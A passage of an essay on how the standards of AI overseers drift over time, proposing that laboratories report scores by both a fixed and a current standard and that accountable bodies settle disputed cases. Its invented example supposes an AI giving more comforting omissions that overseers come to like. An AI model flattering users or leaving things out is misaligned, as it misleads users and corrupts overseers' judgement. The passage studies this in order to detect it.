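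Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which a user's values had clearly been distorted. They warn that this is weak reassurance, because their method detects harm only when a user recognizes it within the same conversation.

A shared change that followed years of public debate is easier to trust than one that came from influence nobody noticed, because people can answer an argument they know about.

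Influence can be bad for people's judgment even when nothing is hidden from them. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw the greatest risk to users' values, users typically asked for moral verdicts outright ("am I wrong") and accepted them with little resistance. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, so their approval is not much of a safeguard.

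Good changes can also happen without argument. Leibo and colleagues point out that people follow and enforce many norms they can't state, such as how close to stand to someone. Some of the Americans who came to accept interracial marriage were probably persuaded by debate, but others may simply have got used to it after their child married someone of another race.

### Reporting two figures

A change can pass all four tests and still be a corruption, so a laboratory needs a way to proceed without knowing who is right. The study of rising standards on Chatbot Arena recommended reporting two scores, one by a fixed standard and one by today's. The same approach could work for overseers.

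In this invented example, the figures are the share of an AI's answers that are acceptable:

| | First-year AI | Year-ten AI |
|---|---|---|
| By the first-year standard | 70% | 60% |
| By the current standard | 75% | 85% |

An ordinary report would give only each year's score, 70% and then 85%, which looks like a large improvement but mixes a change in the AI with a change in the standard. Each row of the table uses a single standard. By the first-year standard the AI has got 10 points worse, and by the current standard it has got 10 points better. This could happen if the newer AI makes more comforting omissions and overseers have come to like them.

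The 60% figure is the hardest to obtain, because the first overseers never saw the newer answers. The laboratory would have to estimate it from decided cases, fictional cases or a frozen AI judge, and publish a range, such as 50% to 70%.

If every answer that passes the first-year standard also passes the current one, the two standards agree on 75% of the newer answers, with 60% passing both and 15% failing both. The other 25% are in dispute. The laboratory could go ahead with the kinds of answer that pass both and refer the disputed kinds to someone else. This resembles the most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider, under which an AI acts only if every version of a person would prefer that to doing nothing. It is also as conservative. If the first standard had been set in 1958, advice supporting an interracial couple would have been in dispute for decades.

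The laboratory should not settle the disputed cases alone, because it has a commercial interest in the more flattering figure. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes safe decisions from legitimate ones, which follow proper procedures, respond to the people they affect, and answer to public or professional norms. A regulator, court or professional body could meet those conditions. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities and the power to bind regulators.

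Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem, because people then have to agree on what is fair. The people taking part in the process will also have absorbed some of the drift. Sahoo concedes that an assembly might freely choose a culture in which AI has more influence, and says that regulators should respect the choice but keep a way to reverse it.

Despite these limits, a decision by an accountable body has advantages over drift, because it has a date, published reasons, and people who must defend it. If the laboratory keeps publishing both figures after the decision, a later body can see what its predecessors gave up and reopen the question.

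The body should also hear from people who are harmed. In the job-loss case, that means asking wives who found out late, as well as the husbands who asked for advice.
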